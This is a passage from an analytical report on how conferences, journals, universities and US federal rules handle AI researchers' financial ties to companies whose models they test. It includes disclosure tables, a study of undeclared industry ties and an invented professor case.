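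Experience at Meta suggests that registering a research plan in advance is not enough. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the company's joint research on the 2020 election had preregistered plans, yet one study disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Even with a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish whatever the result, a company that holds the data can look at the results privately before deciding whether to take part.

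An AI developer could do the same by attacking its own model first and agreeing only to tests it expected to pass. Outsiders could make this harder by writing new requests and choosing their attacks after the developer had committed to publication. They would also need to keep those requests from the developer until the test was over. That may be impossible with a closed model, because every request goes through the developer's service.

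## What conferences and journals require, and what authors declare

Readers can watch for slanted reporting only if they know which authors have ties to companies. Robustness researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. The main ones include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in machine learning, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security and ACM CCS in computer security. Many of their conflict-of-interest rules only keep reviewers from judging papers by people they are close to, which makes selection fairer but doesn't inform readers about company ties. Separate, usually looser rules cover what authors must disclose to readers about these ties.

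### Rules about reviewers

At NeurIPS, authors and reviewers list their jobs on OpenReview, the conference's reviewing website. If an author and a reviewer have both declared the same organisation within the past three years, the reviewer cannot see the paper. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) also counts relatives, doctoral supervisors and their students, and co-authors of research articles from the past three years as conflicts of interest. It tells people to include affiliations such as "20% consulting" and sabbaticals. The 2025 rules, NeurIPS's *Conflicts of Interest*, did not contain this instruction.

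ICML's *2026 Conflict of Interest Definitions* cover jobs held in the past three years. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* covers co-authors from only the past two years. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) counts consulting as an affiliation and excludes reviewers from any organisation that funds the authors' research.

Conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers depend mostly on who wrote the paper, not on whose product it tests. Suppose a university team with no company ties submits a paper describing an attack on Google's Gemini. Under NeurIPS's standard rules, an employee of Google or of its competitor OpenAI could review it if they had never worked with the team. The Google employee might be too hard on the paper and the OpenAI employee too easy, or both might be fair. NeurIPS leaves people to decide whether to report other conflicts that would compromise a review.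 The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy addresses the problem more directly. Its 2027 call for papers requires programme committee members, who review the papers, to declare any competing interests "in relation to the work described".

The job histories that NeurIPS uses are public on OpenReview, so a reader may find a consulting post there that a professor's papers don't mention. These histories are probably the closest thing the field has to a public register of consultants. They rely on professors to keep their entries current, although NeurIPS can reject papers by authors who don't. They also leave out grants, shares and free model access.

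Conferences and the people who run them have ties to companies too. The 2027 IEEE committee list gives Nicolas Papernot's affiliations as the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Google DeepMind, which is more complete than the biography on his research group's website. Meta pays for a USENIX prize for internet security work, but a USENIX committee chooses the winner.

### Rules about what authors tell readers

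The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the most detailed policy. Authors declare their interests in the final version of the paper, which they submit after acceptance. The fuller policy it published for 2024 covers research support, jobs, shares, consulting fees and patents, if the organisation concerned could gain or lose money from the paper. It also encourages authors to declare unpaid roles. Jobs include those an author expects to take, which matters because a professor may be negotiating with a developer while testing its model.

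The policy calls any money threshold arbitrary and suggests that authors declare whatever "could embarrass you were they to become publicly known". It exempts diversified funds, as well as ordinary employees' shares in their own company if those employees publish under the company's name. A professor who owns OpenAI shares but publishes under a university's name would have to declare them.

*Ethics and Etiquette*, written for the 2025 Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference, adapts the IEEE policy and adds a model declaration. In it, an author discloses having done the research as an intern at a company that helped with the analysis and "approved this manuscript prior to publication". Readers of the Google papers discussed above would have learned from a similar sentence that company reviewers had seen the text before publication.

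NeurIPS asks authors about money or other support for the submitted work, and about financial relationships outside it that readers might think had influenced the paper. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML asks authors about conflicts when they submit and again, more briefly, in the final version.

| Conference | What authors declare | Period | Who sees it | In-kind support | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
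| NeurIPS 2026 | Funding, and other relevant financial relationships of any size | 36 months before submission | Readers, after acceptance | Hardware and cloud computing | General ethics penalties, up to loss of publication status |
| ICML 2026 | Financial or other substantive conflicts | None given | Senior organisers at submission, readers after acceptance | Not mentioned | Sanctions or rejection |
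| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Financial and non-financial interests | During the research, plus current and expected jobs (2024 text) | Readers, after acceptance | Equipment and supplies (2024 text) | None given with the rule |
| USENIX Security 2026 | All funding, and any relevant affiliations or interests | None given | Readers, after acceptance | Not mentioned | None given with the rule |
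| Financial Cryptography and Data Security 2025 | Financial and non-financial interests | During the research, plus current and expected jobs | Readers, on publication | Equipment and supplies | None given with the rule |

USENIX's disclosure rule is weaker than it looks in the table. The conference uses a capitalized "MUST" for its requirements on ethics, open data and formatting, but says only that authors "should" list their funding and disclose their interests. It suggests the IEEE policy as an example authors may consider.

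In its 2026 call for papers, ACM CCS does not ask authors to disclose financial ties, though they are also subject to the general publication policies of ACM, the computing society behind the conference. The call does require authors to disclose their use of generative AI. Those who used a chatbot only to correct grammar must say so in the acknowledgements.

ICLR encourages authors to add an ethics statement where appropriate, which can cover subjects such as conflicts of interest and sponsorship. ICLR presents its *Code of Ethics* as a set of principles, not prescriptive rules, so authors have a lot of discretion.

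### What the rules miss

Reviewers at most of these conferences judge a paper without seeing the declaration. Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, and a list of grants could identify a professor. NeurIPS therefore asks for its *Funding Transparency Statement* only once a paper is accepted. A reviewer may approve a test of ChatGPT without knowing that OpenAI paid for it, and by the time readers find out, it is too late to ask for an extra experiment.

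At ICML, the programme chairs and integrity chair see the conflict-of-interest declaration at submission and can pass limited details to reviewers if a conflict matters to the evaluation. ICML's example is company funding for work that "evaluates or promotes the funder's product", which would describe many robustness papers.

Authors can easily leave shares out of a NeurIPS disclosure. The rule covers "financial relationships", which ought to include shares, but its examples are jobs, fees, travel and donated equipment, and NeurIPS tells authors to list "all sources of revenue paid or promised". Someone whose start-up shares have never paid anything could read the rule as including or excluding them. Free use of a model probably counts as third-party support, but NeurIPS names only hardware and cloud computing.

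Whether a role like Kolter's must be declared can depend on a policy's wording. If he submitted a paper on chatbot attacks to NeurIPS in 2026, he would probably have to declare his 2024 pay from OpenAI, because it would fall within the 36 months. An unpaid director of the same foundation might have no financial relationship to report, though the IEEE policy would still encourage that director to declare the role. One of the symposium's model declarations is about a professor who is also chief technology officer of a malware analysis firm, which is close to Kolter's position at Gray Swan.

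*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Nature* requires researchers to declare interests from the previous three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five. A professor whose grant from Google ended three and a half years ago would therefore have to declare it in *PNAS* and *Science* but not in *Nature* or at NeurIPS, although the professor's gratitude to Google, or hope of another grant, would be the same in each case.

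Conferences also put more effort into enforcing their rules on reviewers than into checking what authors tell readers about their finances. The IEEE symposium can immediately reject a paper with incomplete information about conflicts with its committee, and USENIX's chairs may look for missed conflicts in a public database of publications. Neither conference describes a similar check on financial disclosures to readers. ICML can reject papers for unethical conduct and keeps a list of the people responsible, which it may share with other conferences and journals. But someone has to notice an omission first, and an outsider is unlikely to know about an unpublished consulting contract.

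### Preprints and company posts

Many attacks become public before any of these rules apply. Researchers often post a preprint, a version of the paper that has not been reviewed, and NeurIPS, USENIX and the IEEE symposium all allow this while a submission is under consideration. The declaration is due only with the final version. For the first round of USENIX Security 2026, authors submitted papers by August 26, 2025 and final versions by January 15, 2026. A team that posted its preprint on the submission deadline could have had readers and press coverage for almost five months before USENIX expected it to declare any ties.

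Papers that a conference rejects may never include a funding statement. NeurIPS requires one only for accepted papers, but it lets authors make rejected papers public on OpenReview with their names attached.

Developers' blog posts and system cards don't go through a conference. The developer's name is at the top, so the main tie is obvious, but a post may also rely on advice from an outside professor or tests from a company that wants more of the developer's business. No conference can make the developer explain those arrangements. Similarly, Gray Swan's tracker is a company web page, so Gray Swan decides whether to declare Kolter's role at OpenAI.

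The IEEE symposium requires authors who find a flaw to report it during the review process, normally to the company whose product is affected. They don't have to tell readers about a tie to that company until the final version. This order makes sense for protecting users from attacks, but it also lets the company prepare its response to a paper before readers know whether the company helped pay for the work.

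### Undeclared ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared authors' declarations with public records for 295 papers about social media in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked there, or written papers with those companies' employees. They counted a paper as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had such a link within the journal's disclosure period of three, four or five years.

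| What the researchers found | Share of papers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| An author listed as a company employee | 8% | 5% to 12% |
| A competing interest declared | 13% | 10% to 17% |
| A tie visible anywhere in the paper | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| A tie within the journal's period | 49% | 43% to 55% |

One in five papers mentioned a company tie, but nearly half had one. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42%, or about 95, had a tie. The chance that authors disclosed a tie did not clearly rise over time.

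Only 21% of the authors had ties, but 49% of the papers did, because a paper counts if any one of its authors has a tie. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the support, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured in company-years. Three years of support from each of two companies, for example, would count as six. The average was 1.27 and the highest was 33. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

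How serious the undeclared ties are depends partly on what should count as a competing interest. Past collaboration was the most common tie, followed by funding, and jobs were fairly rare. An author who wrote one paper with a Microsoft employee four years before publishing in *Science* would be counted as having a tie, even if the new paper were about Twitter. Many scientists wouldn't consider that a competing interest, and few readers would worry about it. But the mix of ties was similar in papers that disclosed a tie and papers that didn't, so authors were not simply declaring their grants and leaving out old collaborations.

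The count also misses many ties because it relies on public records, which don't normally show gifts, shares, consulting or board seats. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors, they found that public records had shown only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Under this definition, the true share of papers with ties is probably higher than 49%, though not necessarily several times higher, because the people with the most funding tend to have some of it on record already.

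### Editors, reviewers and topics

Editors had ties more often than authors did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had at least one tie. Editors with ties recent enough to disclose handled 35% of those papers, and none of the published papers mentioned the editors' ties.

Some editors also handled papers by their own recent co-authors, which editors are expected to avoid. This happened with 11% of the papers handled by editors with company ties and none of those handled by other editors. The 11% is only about six papers, too few to conclude much from the difference.

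Reviewers are normally anonymous, but 82 had agreed to let the journals name them. About 30% of these had a recent tie, which they may have disclosed privately to the editors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used this rate to estimate that about 80% of all the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate is much less certain than the 49%, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties about as often as those who agreed to be named.

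Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers into five groups by the works they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. They were close to average in the other three groups, on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. Industrial distraction would produce this pattern, since the first subject directs attention to users and the second to the product. The same pattern would appear if companies hired or funded people who already studied users, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

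Papers with ties got about twice as much attention as the rest, including citations by other scientists, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. That could reflect better data, company publicity or more prominent authors.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues withheld their data to avoid identifying individuals, so other researchers cannot rerun the analysis on it. They had a good reason, since a public list would in effect accuse named scientists of breaking journal rules. But readers have to rely on the team's own checks of the funding and employment records.

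### Would AI papers show the same pattern?

Undeclared ties are probably common in robustness research too. Google, Meta and Microsoft all develop AI models, and the researchers who study those models often need the companies' help. Abdalla and Abdalla found that past ties were common among computer science professors at four universities. If the most prominent robustness researchers have the most ties, as in social media research, many of the people who review and select papers probably have them as well.

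But more of the ties in AI may be visible. In the social media study, only 8% of papers had an author listed as a company employee. Employees of AI developers appear openly as authors far more often. For example, the paper by Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues that broke 12 defences listed nine people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. NeurIPS also requires a statement answering specific questions, which should catch some ties that a general request would miss. The undeclared ties in robustness research are therefore more likely to be grants, free credits, shares and consulting than full-time jobs.

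The 49% and 42% aren't reliable estimates for AI robustness research, because they describe a few famous journals, a different subject and four companies that don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. A similar study of AI would not be difficult. Someone could compare the funding statements in 100 attack and defence papers accepted at NeurIPS with the authors' CVs and OpenReview profiles for the previous 36 months. If 40 of the papers had an undeclared tie, the rate among all such papers would probably be between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to show whether undeclared ties are rare or common.

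### Vague and specific declarations

Authors can follow a disclosure rule and still tell readers very little. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) answers a detailed question about funding, free access and past jobs with "the authors declare no competing interests". That may be completely accurate, but readers can't tell whether the authors considered each kind of tie or used the standard phrase because nobody had paid them for this study.

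A specific denial is more informative than a general one and hardly any longer. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of how well language models know Australian clinical policy, has a single author, who reports no "equity, consultancy, advisory role, grant or other financial relationship" with the companies whose models it ranks. The author paid list prices for most of the models, used an ordinary paid Anthropic subscription for the rest and contacted none of the companies before publication. Specific claims like these are easier to disprove, if false, than a general denial.

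The same statement mentions an interest unrelated to companies. The project would continue if the models did badly, and the author had raised the pass mark, which made that result more likely. A robustness researcher who hopes to turn a successful attack into a larger project has a similar interest, but no conference rule based on financial relationships would require them to declare it.

In their own disclosure, Bak-Coleman and colleagues list a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 on which Jevin West was senior personnel but received no money, a paid talk at Amazon, and accommodation that Google and Meta covered at two events. They also report that a research centre two of them belong to has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies in the study. None of the journals' disclosure periods went back far enough to require listing the 2018 grant, but doing so takes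 one line and lets readers decide whether it matters.

Robustness papers can be equally clear about in-kind support. The comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models, for example, states that Nvidia provided computing hours. These examples are too few to show what most authors do.

The fullest declaration is in *AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda whose authors include employees of RAND, a policy research organisation, and Irregular, a testing company. The declaration follows RAND's conflict-of-interest policy. It links particular recommendations to Irregular's services and reports that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. Everett Smith, who did the work while at RAND, declares that he co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. He also declares that the chapter on agents closely matches the start-up's products.

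A list of the recommendations that match Irregular's services is more useful than a list of employers because readers can see which pages to treat with more caution. The list includes the recommendation for more security testing, which Irregular could profit from, but not the proposal for sharing threat intelligence between governments and companies.

RAND also gave the full declaration to the peer reviewers before they read the paper. It asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop and scoring could favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers had to declare their own relationships too. RAND could do this because it did not need to hide the authors' interests, but a double-blind conference could, for example, tell reviewers that a paper on ChatGPT has an author who works for OpenAI. OpenAI employs too many researchers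 for that to identify the author.

Even this declaration has gaps. It omits the size of any shareholding, and it covers the authors from Irregular and Watertight AI but not the one from Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that might also gain from more spending on AI security. The first page lists that affiliation, but readers have to work out the possible conflict themselves.

### A checklist for language model studies

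A newer form could make specific answers more common. In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The checklist, GUIDE-LLM, has 14 items. Most cover details such as the exact model version and the wording of prompts, and the last covers competing interests.

The team started with 29 candidate items drawn from earlier studies, practical guides and existing checklists, including the one NeurIPS used for papers in 2025. It then ran a Delphi study, in which experts vote on proposals in several rounds and the organisers revise them in between. Sixty-eight experts rated the items in the first round and 80 voted in the second. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to stay in. The question about competing interests passed, while items on ethical implications and computing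 costs became optional.

*GUIDE-LLM* is broader than any of the conference rules in one respect, because it covers relationships with any company that has a financial interest in language models, whether or not the study tests that company's model. It lists research funding, joint research, free access to models or computing, current and past jobs, shares, and relatives who work for such a company. Authors should declare these "regardless of whether or not you believe they impacted the research", which rules out a common reason for omitting a tie.

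It is less precise about time and money. It covers projects "within the past years" without giving a number, and has no question about how much anyone received. Authors would have to complete it only if a journal required it, and Feuerriegel and colleagues allow them to leave items blank where they don't apply.

Authors who use the checklist still decide how much detail to give about their ties, and two papers show how much their descriptions can differ. The study of empathic communication contains the general denial quoted above. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* states on its first page that one author works for the bank NatWest but did the research in a personal capacity, and that the bank had no role in the study.

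Nineteen of the checklist's about 80 authors are named in the competing interest statement, and nine of those report funding from OpenAI. Tim Althoff of the University of Washington and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard both declare part-time research posts at Google. Lakkaraju adds that she worked on the checklist entirely as a Harvard faculty member, which implies that Google did not direct her work, but the Google post is still a tie under the checklist's definition.

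The statement names companies and kinds of tie but gives no amounts and little indication of dates, so a reader can't tell whether a grant was small and made several years ago or is large and current. The other authors declare no competing interests. The affiliation list shows that two of them work for Microsoft Research. NeurIPS also allows this approach, since authors don't have to repeat an organisation they have listed as their primary affiliation. But a reader or program counting ties from the competing interest statement alone would record both Microsoft employees as having none.

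## What universities allow and require

Universities usually know more about professors' company ties than readers of their papers do. A university can ask about an outside job before it begins and can refuse permission, while a conference asks authors for a declaration once the work is finished. Universities keep most of what they learn private.

### From a report to a management plan

Stanford has one of the more detailed procedures. Its *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* requires professors to report outside professional work, paid or unpaid, and any financial interest related to their university duties. They must also report the interests of a spouse, partner or dependent child. They file reports when they are hired, at least once a year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest.

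An official appointed by the dean then decides whether the tie could "directly and significantly" influence the professor's university work. If it could, the professor can sell the shares, end the relationship, drop the project or agree to a management plan, which sets out in writing how the professor will keep the two roles apart and limit any bias. The professor and the dean (or the dean's delegate) must both sign the plan before the professor begins the activity, and the school reviews it at least once a year.

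Carnegie Mellon relies much more on professors' own judgement. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflict of Interest/Commitment Policy* (1988), last revised in 2012, calls professors the "first and most important line of defense" and rejects a "quasi-judicial system" for monitoring conflicts. It encourages them to tell a dean or department head about outside commitments regularly. Carnegie Mellon University's *Consulting by Faculty* (1990) requires them to keep the department head informed. Zico Kolter heads a department there, so under this policy his colleagues would report their company work to someone who has company posts himself. There is no sign that this has caused a problem. The university handles conflicts in research under a separate policy.

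Harvard's experience is a reason to doubt that encouraging disclosure is enough. Its guidelines once only "encouraged" professors to consult the university about outside work, and virtually none had disclosed any, according to a 1981 commentary in The Harvard Crimson.

### Time limits and leave

All five universities compared here let full-time professors spend about a day a week on outside work. The Harvard Crimson (1981) reported that Harvard had followed this norm as an unwritten rule for years before proposing to write it down.

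| University | Outside work allowed | What needs approval or review first | Students in a professor's outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | One day a week on average | Possible conflicts go to the dean or department head | Professors should use "prudence"; the department head must approve graduate students' consulting for spin-offs |
| MIT (2025) | 20% of working time | New outside work goes to the department head | Professors should avoid it |
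| Stanford University | 13 days a quarter | Outside jobs, board seats, new companies, stakes of 5% or more, and consulting that overlaps with university work | Banned, with rare exceptions |
| University of California | 39 days an academic year for professors on nine-month contracts | Activities likely to create a conflict of commitment | Needs prior approval |
| ETH Zurich | One day a week without special consent | More than a day a week, board seats, possible conflicts of interest | Needs consent if they are ETH staff |

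The limits on outside work differ more than they appear to. Stanford University's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities by Members of the Academic Council* allows consultants who work by the hour 130 hours a quarter, or 390 over three quarters. UC San Diego's *Conflict of Commitment at a Glance* counts eight hours as a day, so its 39-day limit comes to 312 hours.

None of these limits would allow a full-time professor to work four days a week for a developer, as Yann LeCun did for Facebook. That requires a part-time university appointment or a leave. Under Stanford's formula for part-time appointments, a half-time professor can consult for 45.5 days a quarter. Stanford's full-time professors normally can't be employees of another organisation. *Joint Faculty Employment Between Companies and Universities*, published by UIDP, a network of universities and companies, includes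 sample leave requests and waiver letters, with the University of Washington's arrangements with Facebook and Google as examples.

Limits on days of outside work mostly don't apply during unpaid leave. Stanford lifts its limit, but professors still need approval for an outside job similar to their university work. UC Santa Barbara's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities* lifts the 39-day limit but keeps its reporting and approval requirements. MIT lets professors on leave or sabbatical hold titles such as chief executive, which it forbids at other times. Stanford, however, doesn't let professors take on a significant management role during a sabbatical.

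Looser time rules for professors on unpaid leave make sense if the purpose is to protect the university's time, because the university isn't paying them to teach. But this relaxes the rules at the point when professors have the strongest financial tie to the company, which may be paying their whole salary.

### Shares, board seats and company money

Stanford requires professors to report related shares of any value, except those in funds whose investments they don't control. It also normally bars a professor's lab from accepting gifts or research contracts from a company that the professor consults for or owns 5% of.

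The rule is looser for a company listed on the stock market. The professor's lab can accept its money if the professor has no say in the company's decision to give it, the research is separate from the professor's outside work, and a management plan covers the arrangement. This may be because a single professor rarely has much influence over a large listed company. But if an AI developer became listed, a professor could more easily advise it while taking its grants, even though the professor's shares would be just as valuable as before.

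A 5% threshold also works poorly for AI developers. It would cover the founders of a small testing company, but a professor with $10 million in shares of a developer worth $100 billion would own only 0.01%.

The University of California has widened its definition of compensation. A 2022 draft revision of its policy, *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members*, included stock and stock options. Since July 2024, the definition has also covered in-kind contributions to research, such as laboratory space, equipment, supplies, and staff or students that an outside source supports, according to the university's *New Clarifications and Policy Revisions*. Free use of an AI model could reasonably count as a supply, though the university doesn't list it.

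Universities look more closely at seats on company boards. Stanford and ETH Zurich both require approval in advance. ETH Zurich's professors work under an ordinance of ETH-Rat (2003), the body that governs Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. MIT tells professors on company boards to stay out of discussions that affect MIT. That rule protects the university's interests, but it wouldn't stop a professor on a developer's board from testing the developer's model.

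Stanford and MIT also forbid full-time professors to use titles that imply management. Stanford suggests alternatives such as "Chief Scientific Advisor". Readers can't tell from such a title, or from Kolter's adviser title at Gray Swan, whether the holder owns part of the company.

### Protection for students

Most of the student rules address the danger that a professor will use students as cheap labour for a company. A professor at UC Merced needs the dean's approval before involving a student in outside work, even during unpaid leave. The rule covers any student the professor teaches, supervises or grades, or expects to.

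MIT's advice to graduate students gives the example of a thesis adviser who asks a student to join the adviser's start-up before the student graduates. The working relationship could raise or lower the student's grade. MIT considers the risk greater when the student has no co-adviser or thesis committee.

Stanford's rules come closest to covering a student who wants to attack a model made by their adviser's company but doesn't work for that company. Professors there must be open with students about their outside work and their obligations to companies, and the outside work must not impede students' ability to choose topics or communicate their results.

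Stanford requires an addendum to the professor's consulting contract, which the company must sign or acknowledge. Under the addendum, the consulting cannot limit the professor's right to publish Stanford work and cannot involve Stanford students. The addendum overrides any conflicting terms in the contract. MIT strongly encourages a similar addendum but does not require one, and none of its offices may review or negotiate a professor's private contract. MIT could therefore approve a consulting job without knowing what the professor had promised to keep secret.

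### Who can see the reports

Stanford generally keeps professors' reports and management plans confidential unless the law or a research sponsor requires disclosure, so a reader can't simply look up whether a Stanford professor owns shares in a developer. Lead researchers at California's public universities use a state form, the 700-U, to declare financial interests in a private sponsor of their research. The form is a public record, but it covers only the sponsor, so it would not show a Berkeley professor's OpenAI shares if the federal government paid for the project.

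In January 2012, a journalist asked ETH Zurich for its register of professors' outside interests. ETH refused on privacy grounds, according to the Swiss information commissioner's *Empfehlung* (EDÖB, 2014). It argued that the approved posts were nearly all directorships and management jobs, which anyone could find in the commercial register. That register does list such posts at Swiss companies, but a reader would have to search for each professor by name, and it would not normally include a seat on an American developer's board. In July 2013, the commissioner told ETH that it had not yet justified withholding the documents the journalist requested.

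Some other Swiss institutions do publish such registers. ZHAW's *Register of disclosure of outside professional activities and interests* (2026), from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, lists each professor's outside organisations, functions and starting dates. A cantonal law requires it. The Zurich University of the Arts has published its own every year since 2025, according to ZHdK's *Register of disclosure of outside professional activities and interests*. Both registers cover management and supervisory posts and long-term advisory work.

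The University of Zurich has required professors to enter similar roles in a register since January 2017. According to the university's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a seat on a company's scientific advisory board must be registered, while lecture fees go on a separate yearly statement of earnings. It is unclear from the FAQ whether the public can see the register.

A register like ZHAW's would list a board seat such as Kolter's or a standing advisory role at Google, but probably not a single week of consulting, a research gift or shares. Professors also supply the entries themselves.

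Self-reporting is a weakness of the private systems too. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Cross-sectional audit of secondary occupations with a focus on conflicts of interest* (2023) found that about a third of the almost 900 professors at ETH Zurich and its sister institute in Lausanne had declared at least one outside occupation. Only one of the seven audited institutions, a forest research institute, systematically checked that its records were complete and current. ETH Zurich had introduced a simple electronic reporting system in 2022 but had not yet added checks, according to the full German report, Eidgenössische Finanzkontrolle's *Querschnittsprüfung der Nebenbeschäftigungen mit Schwerpunkt Interessenkonflikte* (2023). The true share of professors with outside work could therefore be higher than a third.

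### US federal rules

Federal funding adds further duties in the United States. The stricter rules come from the Public Health Service, whose agencies include the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its 2011 regulation requires everyone responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of a funded study to tell the university about significant financial interests related to their university work. An interest in a listed company is significant if the person's shares and pay over the previous year are together worth more than $5,000. For a private company, the threshold is more than $5,000 in pay, or shares of any value.

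The university then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the funded research. If so, it must manage the conflict and report it to the agency. It must also publish certain details online or send them within five business days to anyone who asks. These include the researcher's name, the company, the kind of interest and its approximate value. The public disclosure rule covers only senior researchers on the project and only conflicts that the university has confirmed, so the university need not disclose a professor's shares if it decides they don't matter to the study.

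The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, has long set its threshold for disclosure at $10,000 in yearly pay or in shares, or a 5% stake. The university handles the conflict itself and informs NSF only if it can't manage the conflict satisfactorily. NSF does not require the university to tell the public.

Neither set of rules covers what professors do as company employees, or robustness research that a developer supports entirely, whether through a contract, a gift or free use of its models. A university can apply its own policy to company-funded work, as Stanford does, but no federal agency checks the result. The public therefore has the weakest federal right to information about the studies that companies could influence most.

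### An invented professor and student

Suppose Professor Adler works full-time at an American university and spends every Friday advising developer A, a private company worth $100 billion, on how to defend its chatbot. A pays her $3,000 a day, or $117,000 for 39 days, and she owns $400,000 of its shares. One of her doctoral students wants to attack A's chatbot for a thesis chapter.

Adler's one Friday a week of advising is within the time limits at all five universities. It would also be within them if the company had no connection to Adler's research.

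The duty to report is more effective, provided Adler complies. Stanford would have to approve the consulting before it began, since it overlaps with her research. MIT expects her to discuss the job with her department head first and to enter it in the university's system within 30 days of starting. At the University of California, work in the middle of three categories needs no prior approval, and faculty report it only once a year. If Adler's consulting fell into that category, the student could spend most of a year on the attack before a university office learned of the connection.

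MIT's rule is the most likely to prevent the conflict from arising. It requires a professor's outside work to be "separate and distinct" from their university research, with different goals and technical content. Adler's lab attacks chatbots and she advises A on protecting one, so under this rule she would probably have to advise A about something else. A would then lose the advice it most needs, the main benefit that defenders of dual roles hope for. Read strictly, the rule would make it hard for any robustness professor to consult on robustness.

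Her shares are 0.0004% of the company, far below Stanford's 5% threshold. She would still have to report them, and the consulting alone would normally prevent her lab from taking A's money.

The bans on using students don't apply, because Adler's student works only for the university. The student's protection depends on Adler being open and on someone noticing if she discourages the project. Adler might say, perhaps correctly, that the attack is unoriginal. To challenge her, the student would have to complain about the person who will write their job references, and they may hope to work at A.

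A good management plan could reduce that risk, for example by giving the student a second adviser with no tie to A, who would approve the topic, judge the thesis chapter and decide when the paper was ready. Adler could still teach the student how attacks work in general. The dean's office could also ask the student once a year, without Adler present, whether Adler's company job had affected the project. However, the student would get less help from the person who knows the most about the subject.

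Whether an outsider could find out about any of this would depend on who paid for the student's project.

| Who pays | What the university must do under federal rules | What an outsider can get under them |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Manage the conflict and report it to NIH | The company's name, the kind of interest and its approximate value |
| NSF | Manage the conflict, and tell NSF only if it can't | Nothing |
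| A private donor with no federal money | Nothing | Nothing |

NIH could fund the study if, for example, the student tests whether the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. NSF or a private donor is more likely to fund an ordinary jailbreak study. In that case, readers would depend on what Adler chose to declare in the paper.

None of these rules covers a project that never starts. If the student quietly picks a different topic, Adler has nothing to report and the university has nothing to manage.

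### When the university has a conflict too

A university that reviews a professor's ties to a company may have ties to that company itself. It might buy the company's chatbot for every student, or accept the company's money for a new building. The dean who signs Adler's management plan may also be asking A for a donation.

Most of the rules above cover this only when an individual has a personal tie to the company. Carnegie Mellon tells people who could gain from a university purchase to disclose the conflict and, whenever possible, stay out of the decision. Stanford staff may not choose a company they have a tie to as a supplier or promote its products. These rules would not help if the university depended on the company's money but nobody involved had a personal tie to it.

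ETH Zurich's dispute with the journalist showed how such dependence can discourage openness. The journalist had also asked which donors paid for which professorships, and for ETH's contract with the agricultural company Syngenta. ETH named donors only by broad field, and its president offered to explain the contract in person. ETH argued that publishing the details could drive donors to other Swiss universities not covered by the federal openness law. The commissioner rejected its claim that the donor list was a business secret, partly because anyone could find much of the information online. ETH's worry about competition was plausible, but a rule that applied to every university would have removed it.

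### Christopher Stubbs and Harvard

A case at Harvard in October 2026 involved university purchasing, though not a robustness researcher. Christopher Stubbs, a professor of physics and astronomy, had been the senior adviser on generative AI to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. He helped secure its members' access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, and helped design guidance on their use. On October 1, the dean, Hopi Hoekstra, announced that Stubbs was stepping down as adviser. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

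The trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board and advises the company's leaders on the risks and social effects of AI. Anthropic designed it for members with no financial stake in the company, so Stubbs's tie is more one of loyalty and responsibility than of money. Stubbs said in the company's announcement that he used AI in his research every day and had confronted hard questions about it as an educator. He added that "as a grandfather" he wanted to help ensure that AI served humanity's long-term benefit. He declined to comment to the Crimson and referred its questions to Anthropic. A spokesperson for the faculty did not immediately respond.

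The sequence of events does not show that Stubbs favoured Anthropic when he advised Harvard. Claude was one of several models the faculty obtained, and it is widely used. To judge whether there was a conflict at the time, an outsider would need to know when he and Anthropic first discussed the trust and whether he was still advising on purchases then. Neither fact is public.

Hoekstra wrote on October 1 that he would stay on the faculty's committee on generative AI. If that committee discusses which companies' models to buy, his membership in Anthropic's trust gives him a conflict, which he could address by leaving the room for those discussions. Harvard may have privately arranged for him to do so.

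Replacing him with someone who had no tie to Anthropic would have been one solution, but his successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with the company. Experience inside an AI developer can help a university decide how to use that developer's products, but Anthropic's competitors might still wonder whether they would get equal consideration.

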